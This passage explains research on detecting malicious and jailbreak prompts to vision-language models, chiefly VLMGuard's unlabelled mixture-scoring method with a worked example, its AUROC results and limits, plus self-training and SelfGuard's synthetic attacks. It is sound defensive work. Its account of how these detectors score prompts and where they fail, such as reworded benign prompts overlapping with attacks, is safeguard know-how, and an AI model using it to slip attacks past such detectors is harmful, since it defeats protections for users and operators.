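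Self-training on prompts can also help when labels are scarce. In experiments by Dinută and colleagues, a classifier of harmful prompts trained on 200 labelled prompts had an F1 score of 0.748, which rose to 0.795 when the best method added unlabelled prompts. Training on all 77,000 labels gave 0.870. But the unlabelled prompts came from the same benchmark as the labelled ones, and GPT models had written most of that benchmark. With 2,000 labels, the same method lowered F1 on a separate OpenAI dataset from 0.659 to 0.585.

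### Separating a mixture without labels

The detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* began with a month of human labels. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMGuard*, tried to train a detector on user prompts without labelling any of the training pool. Their prompts combine an image with text. They treat the pool as a mixture in which a small share π is malicious:

pool = (1 − π) · benign + π · malicious

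The first stage gives each prompt a provisional label. The program feeds the prompt to a model that accepts images and text, and records its internal representation f. It subtracts the pool's average μ and finds the k directions v₁, v₂, … along which the prompts differ most. Each prompt's score is

score = (1/k) Σ λⱼ (distance of f − μ along vⱼ)²

where λⱼ is larger for directions with more variation. Prompts above a threshold get the label "malicious" and the rest get "benign". In the second stage, a small classifier learns from these labels.

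Suppose there are two directions, with weights of 10 and 2. An ordinary prompt that lies 0.5 along the first and 1 along the second scores (2.5 + 2)/2 = 2.25. A malicious prompt that lies 3 along the first and 1 along the second scores (90 + 2)/2 = 46. The idea is that when attacks are rare, the average is close to the ordinary prompts and far from the attacks.

However, prompts also differ in length and style. When Fang and colleagues reworded harmless prompts by back-translation, the prompts' first-stage scores rose and overlapped more with those of malicious prompts. The second-stage classifier separated the two groups better.

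Fang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a malicious prompt scores higher than a benign one. Guessing gives 50%. In the 2026 version of the paper, when 0.5% of the pool was malicious, VLMGuard averaged 94.8% with representations from one model and 93.0% with those from another. GPT-5.4, asked to judge the prompts directly, averaged 89.4%.

In one test the pool contained a single malicious prompt, and AUROC was still 88.2%. The classifier could hardly have learned from one example what attacks look like, so it probably learned to recognise unusual prompts. That works if most unusual prompts are malicious. To check this, Fang and colleagues added 200 harmless exam-style questions to the pool and another 200 to the test. The classifier gave most of the test questions low scores, but it had seen similar ones in training.

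The method still needs some labels, as Fang and colleagues used 100 labelled prompts to choose the model layer, the number of directions and the threshold. They also built their pools from existing benchmarks, so nobody has shown that the method works on a real service's traffic. AUROC doesn't give the number of false alarms at a usable threshold, and that number matters most when attacks are rare.

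*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains only on harmless pairs of images and text, and creates artificial attacks by altering them, for example by inserting a harmful phrase. The developer therefore does not have to find attacks in the pool, but must know that the original pairs are harmless, which takes some screening if they come from live traffic.
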